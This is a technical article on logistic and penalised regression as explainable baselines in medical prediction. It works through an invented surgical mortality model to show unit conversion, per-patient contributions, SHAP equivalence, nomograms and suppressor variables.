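# Linear and Regularised Models as Explainable Baselines in Medical Prediction, and Why Their Explanations Are Seldom Derived

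## Linear models in medical prediction and the claim that they explain themselves

A prediction model in medicine is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's measurements into the probability of a diagnosis or a future event. Suppose a surgical team wants to know how likely a patient is to die within 30 days of a heart operation. The team has records of earlier patients: age, other illnesses, laboratory values, details of the surgery, and whether each patient survived. The usual tool for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which gives every predictor a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

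log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of death, x₁ to xₖ are the patient's values on k predictors, and β₁ to βₖ are the coefficients. The left-hand side is the log-odds of death. Raising x₁ by one unit while the other predictors stay fixed adds β₁ to the log-odds. A reader who has the coefficients but not the intercept, β₀, can compare the odds of two patients but cannot calculate the risk of either.

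Researchers often include a linear model in a study partly because they expect readers to understand it. How much a reader can learn from the formula is a separate question from whether anyone in the study explains it.

### Penalised regression

Ordinary logistic regression needs many events for each predictor. An online course chapter, *Penalised Regression*, gives a version of the surgical example with 200 patients, 40 deaths and 50 candidate predictors. A common rule of thumb is 10 to 20 events per predictor, so 40 deaths would support only two to four. A model fitted with all 50 will fit the noise in those 200 records and predict poorly for new patients. Adding or removing a few patients can change the coefficients greatly, and if everyone with a certain laboratory finding happened to die, the coefficient for that finding goes to infinity. The problem is worse in genomic studies, which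 may have 20,000 gene measurements on 200 patients, because the ordinary fit has no unique solution when predictors outnumber patients.

Penalised regression, also called regularised regression, is the standard remedy. Fitting a logistic regression means finding the coefficients that minimise a loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to what actually happened. The penalised version minimises

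loss(β) + λ × penalty(β)

where the penalty grows with the size of the coefficients and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 the result is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero until only the intercept, which analysts normally leave out of the penalty, has any effect. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation: they hide part of the data, fit the model on the rest, check its predictions on the hidden part, and repeat this for many values of λ. Three penalties are in common use:

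- Ridge: Σ βⱼ²
- Lasso: Σ |βⱼ|
- Elastic net: α Σ |βⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ βⱼ², with α between 0 and 1

Ridge shrinks every coefficient but drops no predictors. It suits correlated measurements such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Ordinary regression cannot reliably divide their shared effect and may give one of them the wrong sign, whereas ridge pulls the two coefficients towards a common, modest value. The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, removing those predictors, and a model with five to ten predictors is easier for clinicians to use than one with 50. When two predictors are strongly correlated, however, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. The elastic net, a compromise between the two methods, can also set coefficients to zero but is more likely than the lasso to keep correlated predictors together.

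The size of a coefficient depends on the predictor's units. A drug dose in kilograms has a coefficient a million times larger than the same dose in milligrams, and the penalty would shrink it far more. Analysts therefore rescale each predictor to a standard deviation of one before fitting, and common software then converts the coefficients back to the original units. Readers need to know which scale a printed coefficient is on to interpret it. The coefficient is also too small by design, because the penalty adds some bias to make predictions steadier.

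### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with correlated measurements before regression by replacing the original predictors with principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original predictors, and the weights are called loadings. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from patient to patient, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. An analyst with 30 overlapping laboratory values might keep five components and use them in a logistic regression to predict death. PCA does not use the outcome, so a component that captures much of the variation may be unrelated to death.

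Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each measurement as a mixture of hidden sources and estimates those sources. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the textbook example, each scalp electrode records a blend of brain activity, eye blinks and muscle noise, which ICA tries to separate. The estimated sources can then serve as predictors. With either method, substituting the loadings back into a regression on the components still gives a weighted sum of the original measurements, but the components may not mean anything to a clinician.

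### What a baseline is for

Many studies fit a linear or regularised model beside a random forest or a neural network as an explainable baseline. The baseline sets a standard of accuracy, since a network that does no better than a lasso has gained nothing from its complexity, and it also serves as the version people can supposedly understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggested making such comparisons compulsory. Any organisation that introduced a black-box model, meaning one too complicated or too secret for people to follow, would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were. This would force the organisation to try those methods, and would show whether it had gained anything by giving up transparency.

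Reporting an accuracy figure fully meets that demand. Explaining the baseline is extra work, and it is easy to skip because linear models are widely thought to need no explanation.

### Where the claim comes from

The classifications in surveys of explainable AI reflect the view that linear models explain themselves. An influential example in medicine is *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Tjoa and Guan, 2019), which separates methods whose output a person can perceive directly, such as a heat map over a scan, from methods whose interpretability depends on mathematical structure. It places linear combinations of variables in the mathematical group as the simplest interpretable model, and also puts PCA there, under feature extraction. Tjoa and Guan wrote that models built on linearity are inherently simple and so "have been considered obviously interpretable". They acknowledged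 that researchers often assume an algorithm is interpretable without testing it on human subjects, and their own table lists no human test for any linear or additive model. They did not think the assumption necessarily wrong, but they were more doubtful about extracted features, because the "significant" directions an analyst finds may still combine many variables and have no plain meaning.

Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023), in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, reviewed 198 articles published up to October 2022. Their taxonomy has a class of models that are interpretable by design, which includes sparse linear models and "linear regression (Lasso)" alongside decision trees and rule-based systems. They hold that such models explain themselves globally through their transparent structure and locally through, for instance, the weight of a particular feature. Eighteen per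 cent of the articles built their solution on a model from this class and 75% on deep learning. Those percentages do not measure how common linear models are in medical research, because the search required a form of the word "explainable" in the title or keywords and would have missed a study that fitted a lasso as a comparator and never discussed explanation. When the reviewers describe interpretable solutions from their sample, they name rule learners, network analysis, logic programming and patient-similarity models, but give no worked clinical example of the lasso.

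Other authors repeat the classification with varying qualification. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, write that the weights of a linear model explain how it transforms features into a prediction, and that a weight is easy to read as the expected change per unit of its predictor with the others fixed. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also list linear models first among the inherently interpretable ones, but spend most of the discussion on practical problems, including correlated features, confounding and inputs that mean nothing to people.

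### Rudin's case

Rudin makes the strongest argument for using such models, which is that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it. She objects to fitting an opaque model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, it would be equivalent to that model and could replace it. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient belongs to the other 10%.

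A linear model faithfully explains its own predictions, but its linear form does not make it a faithful explanation of another model, even when their outputs agree. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could track the score without using the same inputs.

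Rudin denies that opaque models are in general more accurate, which is the usual defence of them, and she thinks the claim is weakest for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of clinical measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to read the models let the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. She also expects accurate simple models to exist because finite data usually permit a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) add that on tabular data it is often difficult even to beat logistic regression, though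 they grant neural networks an advantage on raw data such as images and sound.

Interpretable models also have practical advantages. A doctor who can see the formula can see what it leaves out and adjust for it. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A short formula also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, so with a 1% rate of typing errors, over half of its questionnaires would contain a mistake. Her medical example is a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Doctors already rely on hundreds of scoring systems, which are sparse linear models with whole-number coefficients. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box where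 an interpretable model performs equally well.

Mumuni and Mumuni do not accept the premise about accuracy. They present accuracy and interpretability as opposing trends, with linear models at the low-accuracy end, though they allow that simple models compete well on simpler problems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how complex the prediction problems in ordinary patient records are.

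Rudin's argument also covers fewer models than the surveys' category does. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to make it useful to its users. For tabular data, that usually means few predictors, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and predictors that mean something. A lasso that keeps eight clinical variables fits this description. A ridge regression on 300 texture features from a CT scan is also linear, but her argument gives it little support. When the Rashomon set is large, meaning that many models fit almost equally well, a small change in the data can produce a completely different model. Rudin welcomes this because it lets experts choose a model they find sensible, but it should worry a reader who takes the chosen coefficients for facts about the disease.

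### Three meanings of "explanation"

Rudin remarks in passing that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Clinical use needs a third meaning, because doctors and patients also ask about individuals. An explanation can describe how the model computes its output, why a particular patient got a particular risk, or what drives the disease.

Anyone with the full specification of a linear model can reproduce every prediction by hand, without approximation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) criticises the "interpretable" label as inaccurate and often misleading, but still counts the coefficients as a complete and faithful description of the model. The linear form does not guarantee that a non-expert will find that description plausible. According to *Survey of explainable machine learning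 with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), a linear model is relatively easy to interpret only if its attributes are homogeneous. Clinical models combine attributes measured in years, in millimoles and as yes-or-no answers. In *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, Salih and Wang (2024) reject the "white box" label and want simple models to face the same demands for explanation as complex ones. A logistic regression with hundreds of predictors is also as hard to understand as many black boxes.

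The coefficients of a linear model are the same for every patient, so they do not by themselves explain why a particular patient received a particular risk. A predictor with a large coefficient may add nothing to the risk of someone whose value is typical. Explaining one patient's risk requires each predictor's contribution, which is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and that of a reference patient. This is easy to calculate for a linear model, but someone still has to choose the reference, state it, and do the calculation.

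Making a model transparent does not reveal what causes a disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. In their simulated population, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Older age also causes kidney disease, and diabetes causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions. They trained a model to predict kidney disease in 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. In 100,000 new patients, the model was well calibrated and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, meaning that it ranked a patient with the disease above one without it about 80% of the time.

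SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the predictors, gave a misleading account of the causes. Insulin had the strongest association with the outcome, although it had no effect on the kidneys, because it acted as a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis. Higher age was associated with lower risk, the reverse of the true relationship, because the data included only people ill enough to be in hospital. Smoking mattered least because blood pressure already provided the same information. A patient who acted on these results might stop taking insulin.

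The simulated model was an ensemble of decision trees, but Carriero and colleagues stress that their conclusion applies equally to models that are transparent by design, because the distortions come from the data. In regression, the mistake is called the Table 2 fallacy, which means treating every coefficient in a multivariable model as a causal effect when the assumptions for that typically hold for one variable at most.

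Tjoa and Guan describe a real example of this, a logistic regression for death from pneumonia in which asthma had a negative weight, as if it protected patients. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. The weight was visible and described the data correctly, but anyone who used it to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that made asthma look protective.

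## What can be derived from a penalised regression: a worked example

Suppose the surgical team's analysts fit a lasso to predict death within 30 days of a heart operation, and it keeps three predictors: age, systolic blood pressure and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The model is invented, and its round numbers make the arithmetic easy to check. The analysts standardised the predictors before fitting, so each coefficient is the change in log-odds per standard-deviation increase. The coefficients are 0.50 for age, −0.30 for systolic pressure and 0.40 for creatinine, and the intercept is −2.0.

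A reader can use these four numbers to rank the predictors, because standardised coefficients have no units. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) gives the usual interpretation, that the predictor with the largest absolute coefficient is the most important. Here that is age. But a clinician cannot tell from the ranking how one more year of age changes the prediction, or why a particular patient is at high risk.

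### Returning to the original units

An analyst standardises a value by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (SD). Dividing a standardised coefficient by its predictor's SD gives the coefficient per original unit, and raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio.

| Predictor | Mean (SD) | Standardised coefficient | Coefficient per unit | Odds ratio per unit | Odds ratio per SD |
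|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, years | 65 (10) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Systolic pressure, mmHg | 130 (20) | −0.30 | −0.015 | 0.985 | 0.74 |
| Creatinine, mg/dL | 1.1 (0.4) | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 1.49 |

The intercept changes as well, because the new formula no longer subtracts the means:

−2.0 − (0.05 × 65) + (0.015 × 130) − (1.0 × 1.1) = −4.40

The converted model is therefore

log-odds of death = −4.40 + 0.05 × age − 0.015 × systolic pressure + 1.0 × creatinine

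and it gives every patient exactly the same risk as the standardised version. The two intercepts describe different people. Bonnett, Snell and colleagues, in *A guide to presenting clinical prediction models*, explain that the intercept is the log-odds for someone whose predictors are all zero, or for someone with average values if the analyst has centred the predictors on their means. So −2.0 belongs to a patient aged 65 with a pressure of 130 and a creatinine of 1.1, whose risk is 12%. The −4.40 belongs to a newborn with no blood pressure, and its only use is to make the sum come out right.

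Creatinine's odds ratio of 2.72 is larger than the 1.05 for age only because of the units. An increase of 1 mg/dL is two and a half standard deviations of creatinine, while one year is a tenth of a standard deviation of age. Clinical papers often report odds ratios for larger steps. *Prognostic value of NT-proBNP added to clinical parameters*, a study of two-year prognosis in chronic heart failure, gives odds ratios of 1.23 per ten years of age and 1.46 per 100 μmol/L of uric acid in its clinical model. An odds ratio is also not a ratio of risks. In the invented model, ten more years multiply the odds by 1.65 for everyone, but the average patient's risk rises from 12% to 18%, while a risk of 46% rises to 59%.

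### Explaining one patient's risk

A patient aged 80 arrives with a systolic pressure of 110 and a creatinine of 1.9. Taking the average patient as the reference, the contributions are:

- Age: 0.05 × (80 − 65) = 0.75
- Systolic pressure: −0.015 × (110 − 130) = 0.30
- Creatinine: 1.0 × (1.9 − 1.1) = 0.80

The contributions add up to 1.85. Adding the reference patient's −2.0 gives a log-odds of −0.15, and 1 / (1 + e^0.15) is 0.46. The model puts this patient's risk of death at about 46%, against 12% for the reference patient. Raised creatinine and older age account for most of the difference, in nearly equal parts, and low blood pressure accounts for the rest. Creatinine contributes slightly more than age, although age has the larger standardised coefficient, because this patient is two standard deviations above the mean for creatinine and only one and a half for age.

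A paper on credit risk, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), uses the same kind of sum for its reference explanation of logistic regression and calls it complete and exact. The sum is calculated the same way for a lasso model. A predictor that the lasso dropped contributes zero for every patient, but it may still be relevant to the disease.

The choice of reference does change the contributions. Compared with a 50-year-old whose pressure is 120 and creatinine 0.9, and whose risk is about 6%, the same patient's contributions are 1.50 for age, 0.15 for pressure and 1.00 for creatinine, so age is now clearly the largest. The predicted risk is still 46%, and both sets of contributions are correct. The first explains why this patient's risk is higher than the typical surgical patient's, and the second why it is higher than that of a fairly healthy 50-year-old.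 *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) defines one form of risk prediction as the difference between an individual and a stated reference individual. The mean is the usual default, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case. In a liver disease model that Bonnett and colleagues use as their example, the average patient has a value of 0.285 for cirrhosis, although a real patient either has cirrhosis or does not.

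### What the reader loses when constants are missing

Without the intercept, a reader can still calculate that this patient's odds of death are e^1.85, or about 6.4, times the average patient's, but that is compatible with almost any risk. If the average patient's risk were 2%, this patient's would be 11%; if it were 50%, this patient's would be 86%. Estimating the intercept from the study's overall death rate gives a closer but still wrong answer, because the average risk in a group differs from the risk of a patient with average predictor values. If the three predictors were independent and normally distributed, about 14% of the invented patients would die, and a reader who took 14% as the average patient's risk would estimate the 80-year-old's at about 50%.

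Without the scaling constants, a reader who has the standardised coefficients and the intercept of −2.0 has a complete formula but can't apply it correctly to a patient. Entering the raw values gives a risk of 99.7%. Using a standard deviation from another hospital gives a more believable error. If creatinine there had the same mean but an SD of 0.8, the patient's risk would come out at 37%. Combining the original-unit coefficients with the standardised model's intercept of −2.0 gives 90%.

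The literature review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* calls it imperative to present both the coefficients and the intercept. According to *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?*, reviewers usually receive a large table of odds ratios or hazard ratios with p-values instead. It compares publishing without the equation to a recipe that omits the quantities. In models of survival over time, the baseline survival probability takes the place of the intercept, and a table of hazard ratios without it is just as incomplete.

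### SHAP gives the same contributions

Many studies that fit a linear model also run SHAP on it. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the patient's values one at a time. It records how much the expected output changes when each predictor becomes known, and averages those changes over every possible order. The method is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players.

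Take the log-odds as the output and treat the predictors as independent. Before anything is known about the patient, the expected log-odds is −2.0. Learning that the patient is 80 moves it to −1.25, a change of 0.75. If creatinine comes first, the expected log-odds is already −1.20, and learning the age moves it to −0.45, which is again a change of 0.75. The model has no interactions, so all six orders give the same answer, and the average is 0.75. The SHAP values are therefore the contributions already calculated by hand:

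SHAP value = coefficient × (patient's value − mean value)

Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive this as a corollary in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, where they also remark that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Their corollary gives the starting value as the model's constant, which is right only when the predictors are centred. A reader who applied it to the original-unit formula would start from −4.40 and put the patient's risk at 7%. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the general version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Its starting value is the constant plus each coefficient times its predictor's mean, which comes to −2.0 here.

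So a study that runs SHAP on its lasso, on the log-odds scale, gets a convenient plot but no new information. The match depends on the scale, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) works out separate Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision. On the probability scale, a variable's contribution depends on the order in which the variables are added. For the worked patient, age adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 17 if it comes last. Averaging over the six orders, with the average patient as the only reference, splits the rise from 12% to 46% into 14 points for age, 6 for pressure and 15 for creatinine (one point too many because of rounding). These numbers are easier to tell a patient, but they are no longer a coefficient times a distance.

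The match also depends on how SHAP treats correlated predictors. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. Their version of SHAP accounts for what the known values imply about the unknown ones. If age and creatinine had a correlation of 0.5 and followed a joint normal distribution, learning that a patient is 80 would also raise the expected creatinine. The contributions would become 0.65 for age and 0.90 for creatinine, with the same total as before.

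Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version is right for its own purpose, and their examples are convincing. The interventional version is the coefficient times the predictor's distance from its mean, however the predictors are correlated. The observational version can credit a predictor that the model does not contain. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The observational values still gave importance to body mass index because it is correlated with the predictors in the model. Crediting a predictor that is not in the formula is wrong if the question is how the model arrived at 46%.

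Observational values can have the advantage when the goal is discovery. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso. The lasso had picked single genes out of correlated groups, so ranking genes by the observational values recovered more of the 40. Switching to an elastic net spread the weight across correlated genes within the model itself.

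### Nomograms and integer scores

Clinicians rarely calculate e^0.15 at the bedside, so researchers turn models into paper tools such as nomograms. A nomogram has one ruler per predictor, and the user reads off the points for each, adds them up, and finds the total on a scale of risk. To build one, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by the range of its predictor and gives 100 points to the largest result. Here that is age, which has a range of 40 to 90 and a result of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on the log-odds scale, so one point equals 0.025. Systolic pressure from 80 to 180 is then worth up to 60 points, and creatinine from 0.5 to 2.5 up to 80.

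The pressure scale is reversed because low pressure raises the risk. The worked patient gets 80 points for age, 42 for pressure and 56 for creatinine, a total of 178. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 180 and a creatinine of 0.5 has the lowest possible total, zero, and a log-odds of −4.60. Adding 178 × 0.025 gives the worked patient's log-odds of −0.15, which is again a risk of 46%. The points are therefore contributions measured from the lowest-risk patient on the chart, a reference few readers would think to ask about.

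A nomogram also contains the intercept, within the scale that converts points to risk. *Open Source Repository and Online Calculator of Prediction Models* notes that cancer researchers often publish nomograms without the coefficients, and shows how to recover the equation by digitising the drawing and fitting logit(p) = a + b × score. For the invented chart, this would give a = −4.60 and b = 0.025. Hong and Hong (2023), in *simpleNomo*, provide software that does the reverse, drawing a nomogram from the published coefficients, intercept and ranges without patient data. They had 31 volunteers read nomograms for five patient cases. Of 154 judgements of high or low risk, 129 agreed with the model, and all the mistakes concerned a patient whose risk was only 0.02 from the threshold. A website or phone app calculates risk more accurately, but *A generic nomogram for multinomial prediction models*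 argues that nomograms are useful today because they let people see how the model works.

An integer score goes further and changes the model. Bonnett and colleagues give the steps. The analyst divides each continuous predictor into bands, multiplies the coefficient by the distance between each band's midpoint and that of a reference band, decides how much log-odds one point stands for, and rounds. If one point stands for 0.25 and age bands span ten years, someone in their eighties has a midpoint of 85 and gets 0.05 × 20 / 0.25 = 4 points. A pressure between 100 and 120 gets 1 point (rounded from 1.2), and a creatinine between 1.7 and 2.1 gets 3 (rounded from 3.2). The worked patient scores 8, which corresponds to a risk of 50%, compared with 46% from the equation. The day before their eightieth birthday, the same patient would have scored 6, or 38%, whereas the equation's risk rises only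 from 45% to 46% over that whole year.

Simplifying a regression equation often introduces only a small error. In Bonnett and colleagues' liver disease example, one patient's risk of dying within a year is 0.44 by the equation, 0.46 by the points score and 0.40 by the nomogram. Bonnett and colleagues ask developers to validate the simplified score as if it were a new model, and to print the table that links points to risk. They also warn against the common shortcut of building scores from odds ratios, because the model adds their logarithms. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, avoid rounding by searching directly for the whole-number coefficients that classify patients best. They used this method to build a screening tool for sleep apnoea. Many readers meet regressions as simplified scores. Among 120 models examined in *External validation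 of multivariable prediction models*, the developers had presented 62 as simplified scores, 42 as regression models and 10 as nomograms.

### Salih and Wang's objections

Salih and Wang list eight difficulties with calling linear models explainable, and the worked patient example above resolves three of them.

They hold that a linear model offers no explanation for an individual, because a coefficient is an average effect over everyone in the training data. Their example is a mortgage applicant who wants to know what weakened the application. Software usually does print only the coefficients, but in a model without interactions each coefficient applies exactly to every person, so contributions like the worked patient's would show the applicant what counted against them. Chen and colleagues tried almost the same case, with a logistic regression for loan default. They ranked each applicant's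 features by contribution and reset them to the mean one at a time. Resetting them in order of coefficient times distance from the mean lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than following the observational ranking.

Salih and Wang also say that linear models cannot show how predictors contribute to each class, and that separate explanation methods are indispensable for this. With two classes, the log-odds of survival is the log-odds of death with the sign reversed, so the worked patient's contributions to survival are −0.75, −0.30 and −0.80, and the predicted chance of survival is 54%. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) interprets SHAP values in the same way, with positive values pushing towards the outcome and negative values away from it. It needs one set per class only when there are more than two classes. If Salih and Wang mean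 that predictors may matter more among patients who die than among those who survive, that is also simple to calculate. If the patients who died were 73 years old on average and the survivors 64, age would contribute an average of 0.40 among those who died and −0.05 among the survivors.

Their third claim is that scaling destroys the units, so that nobody can say what a one-unit change does. A companion paper, *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (Salih, 2024), gives the example of telling a patient how one more kilogram affects the risk of heart disease, and calls for methods that would return scaled results to the original units. The analyst can do this by dividing each coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation, or by the predictor's range if it was rescaled to run from zero to one. The complaint holds against any study that discards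 or fails to publish its scaling constants. It also has some force for a log-transformed predictor, which has no fixed effect per unit, though the analyst can report the effect of a doubling.

Their point about correlated predictors still holds. The contributions add up to the right risk, but the split between age and creatinine may be partly arbitrary, and in real patients one predictor seldom changes while the others stay fixed. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, also find that when inputs are strongly correlated, the weights can vary greatly from one dataset to the next.

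### Uncertainty and a checklist

Salih and Wang are also right that a confidence interval around a coefficient does not tell a patient how certain their own risk is. The invented model was not fitted to data, so its 46% has no interval. For a real example, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, fitted a lasso with eight candidate predictors to 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, to predict death within 30 days. They then fitted the same kind of model to a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died. The smaller model estimated one person's risk at 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. Each predictor's contribution to that 0.24 could be calculated exactly, but the estimate would still be too uncertain to be of much use for a decision.

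The intervals came from bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new sample of patients from the original data, with replacement, and repeats the entire model-building process on it, including the selection of predictors. After many repetitions (Riley and colleagues used 10,000), the analyst applies all the resulting models to the same patient and takes the interval from the spread of predicted risks. Other researchers can do this for new patients only if the developers release the bootstrap models, or the original data with the code. For an unpenalised regression, the variances and covariances of the coefficients are enough to calculate the interval. Riley and colleagues think developers should always calculate it, but they do not recommend telling every patient what it is, since some will not want it or benefit from it.

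Someone also has to say what the explanation does not support. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, would make this the job of whoever provides the explanation, and drafted such a card for SHAP in medical diagnosis. They had complex models in mind, but a reader can misuse a coefficient just as easily. The current reporting guideline for prediction models, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), covers regression and machine learning alike. For a penalised regression, a complete explanation would contain:

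- The outcome, its time limit and the class that the model predicts, here death within 30 days of surgery.
- Every non-zero coefficient in original units, with the coding of any categories, and the intercept or baseline survival that belongs with them.
- The mean and standard deviation of each predictor, if any printed coefficient is on the standardised scale.
- The type of penalty, the value of λ, and the candidate predictors that the model dropped.
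- A reference patient, described in clinical terms, and that patient's risk.
- The contributions for at least one real or realistic patient, with the sum that leads from the reference risk to the predicted risk.
- For SHAP values, the scale (log-odds or probability) and the treatment of correlated predictors.
- For a nomogram or integer score, the full equation beside it, the table or scale that links points to risk, and a check of how far the simplified risks stray from the equation's.
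- An interval for the patient's risk that takes the whole fitting process into account, and the material others need to calculate one for their own patients.
- A plain statement that the contributions describe the model's arithmetic, and that lowering this patient's creatinine to 1.1 would lower the predicted risk to 28% without necessarily changing the patient's chance of dying.

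## What mathematical analysis shows about reading coefficients

In the invented surgical model, one more year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death if systolic pressure and creatinine stay the same. This describes the formula exactly. Readers usually want it to describe patients too, but whether it does depends on how the predictors are related and how the penalty changed the coefficient.

### Holding the other predictors fixed

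A coefficient compares two sets of inputs that differ by one unit in one predictor and agree in all the others. An analyst can always enter such a pair into the formula, but there may be no such pair of patients. Suppose a model contains both weight and body mass index (BMI). Someone who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 80 kg has a BMI of 27.7. The BMI coefficient gives the change in the prediction when BMI rises to 28.7 and weight stays at 80 kg, which would require the person to be 3 cm shorter. If a model contains age and the square of age, no two patients can differ in one and agree in the other, so neither coefficient can be interpreted by itself.

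Correlated predictors cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose age and creatinine have a correlation of 0.5 among the surgical patients, so that patients who are ten years older have a creatinine 0.2 mg/dL higher on average. Their log-odds of death is then higher by 0.70, with 0.50 from age and 0.20 from creatinine. The age coefficient gives only the 0.50 because it compares patients with equal creatinine. Leaving creatinine out of the model would give an age coefficient of roughly 0.07 per year instead of 0.05 for the same patients. Two studies may therefore report different age coefficients without disagreeing, if their models contain different predictors.

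When two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, patients with the same value of one vary in the other by only 31% of its usual standard deviation. Hardly any patients differ by a full standard deviation in one predictor while matching on the other, so the coefficient is mostly an extrapolation.

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) argue in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* that unconditional claims about the interpretability of linear models have no scientific basis. One of their objections is that changing units changes the weights, which standardising the predictors mostly fixes. Another is that correlation makes the weights confusing. Standardising does not fix this, because rescaling leaves correlations unchanged.

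### Suppressor variables

A predictor can also have a large coefficient without being related to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) brought this problem to the attention of brain researchers, who use linear models to combine recordings from many channels. A channel that contains only noise may get a substantial weight, while one that carries the signal may get none.

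The smallest example has two predictors. Let s be the signal that determines the outcome, and let d be a disturbance that is independent of s, both with an average of zero. The analyst cannot measure s directly and has only

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its error is

w₁(s + d) + w₂d − s = (w₁ − 1)s + (w₁ + w₂)d

Because s and d are independent, the mean squared error is (w₁ − 1)² var(s) + (w₁ + w₂)² var(d). It is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which makes the model subtract the disturbance and recover the signal exactly. If s and d vary equally, x₁ alone explains half the variation in the outcome, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. x₂ is a suppressor variable, a predictor that is unrelated to the outcome but has a nonzero coefficient because it cancels noise in another predictor.

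These weights are the best possible, so more data would only make the analyst more certain of them. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same pair of predictors and note that anyone who read the weights as measures of importance would conclude that both predictors contribute equally.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a version with a yes-or-no outcome. In their version x₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, x₂ averages zero in both, and the noise in the two predictors is correlated. The weights of the best linear rule have the ratio

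w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁ / σ₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. One of the settings they plot has a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5. There the suppressor's weight is very slightly larger in size than the real predictor's. The best rule that uses x₁ alone would classify 87% of cases correctly, and the best rule that uses both would classify 97%. If the noise in x₁ had three times the standard deviation of the noise in x₂, the suppressor's weight would be 2.4 times as large as the real predictor's. Keeping only the largest coefficients therefore gives no protection.

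Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a clinical case, a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the pressure. To put invented numbers on this, suppose typical systolic pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age, and the log-odds of disease rises by 0.04 for every mmHg above what is typical for the patient's age. The model is then

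log-odds = constant + 0.04 × pressure − 0.02 × age

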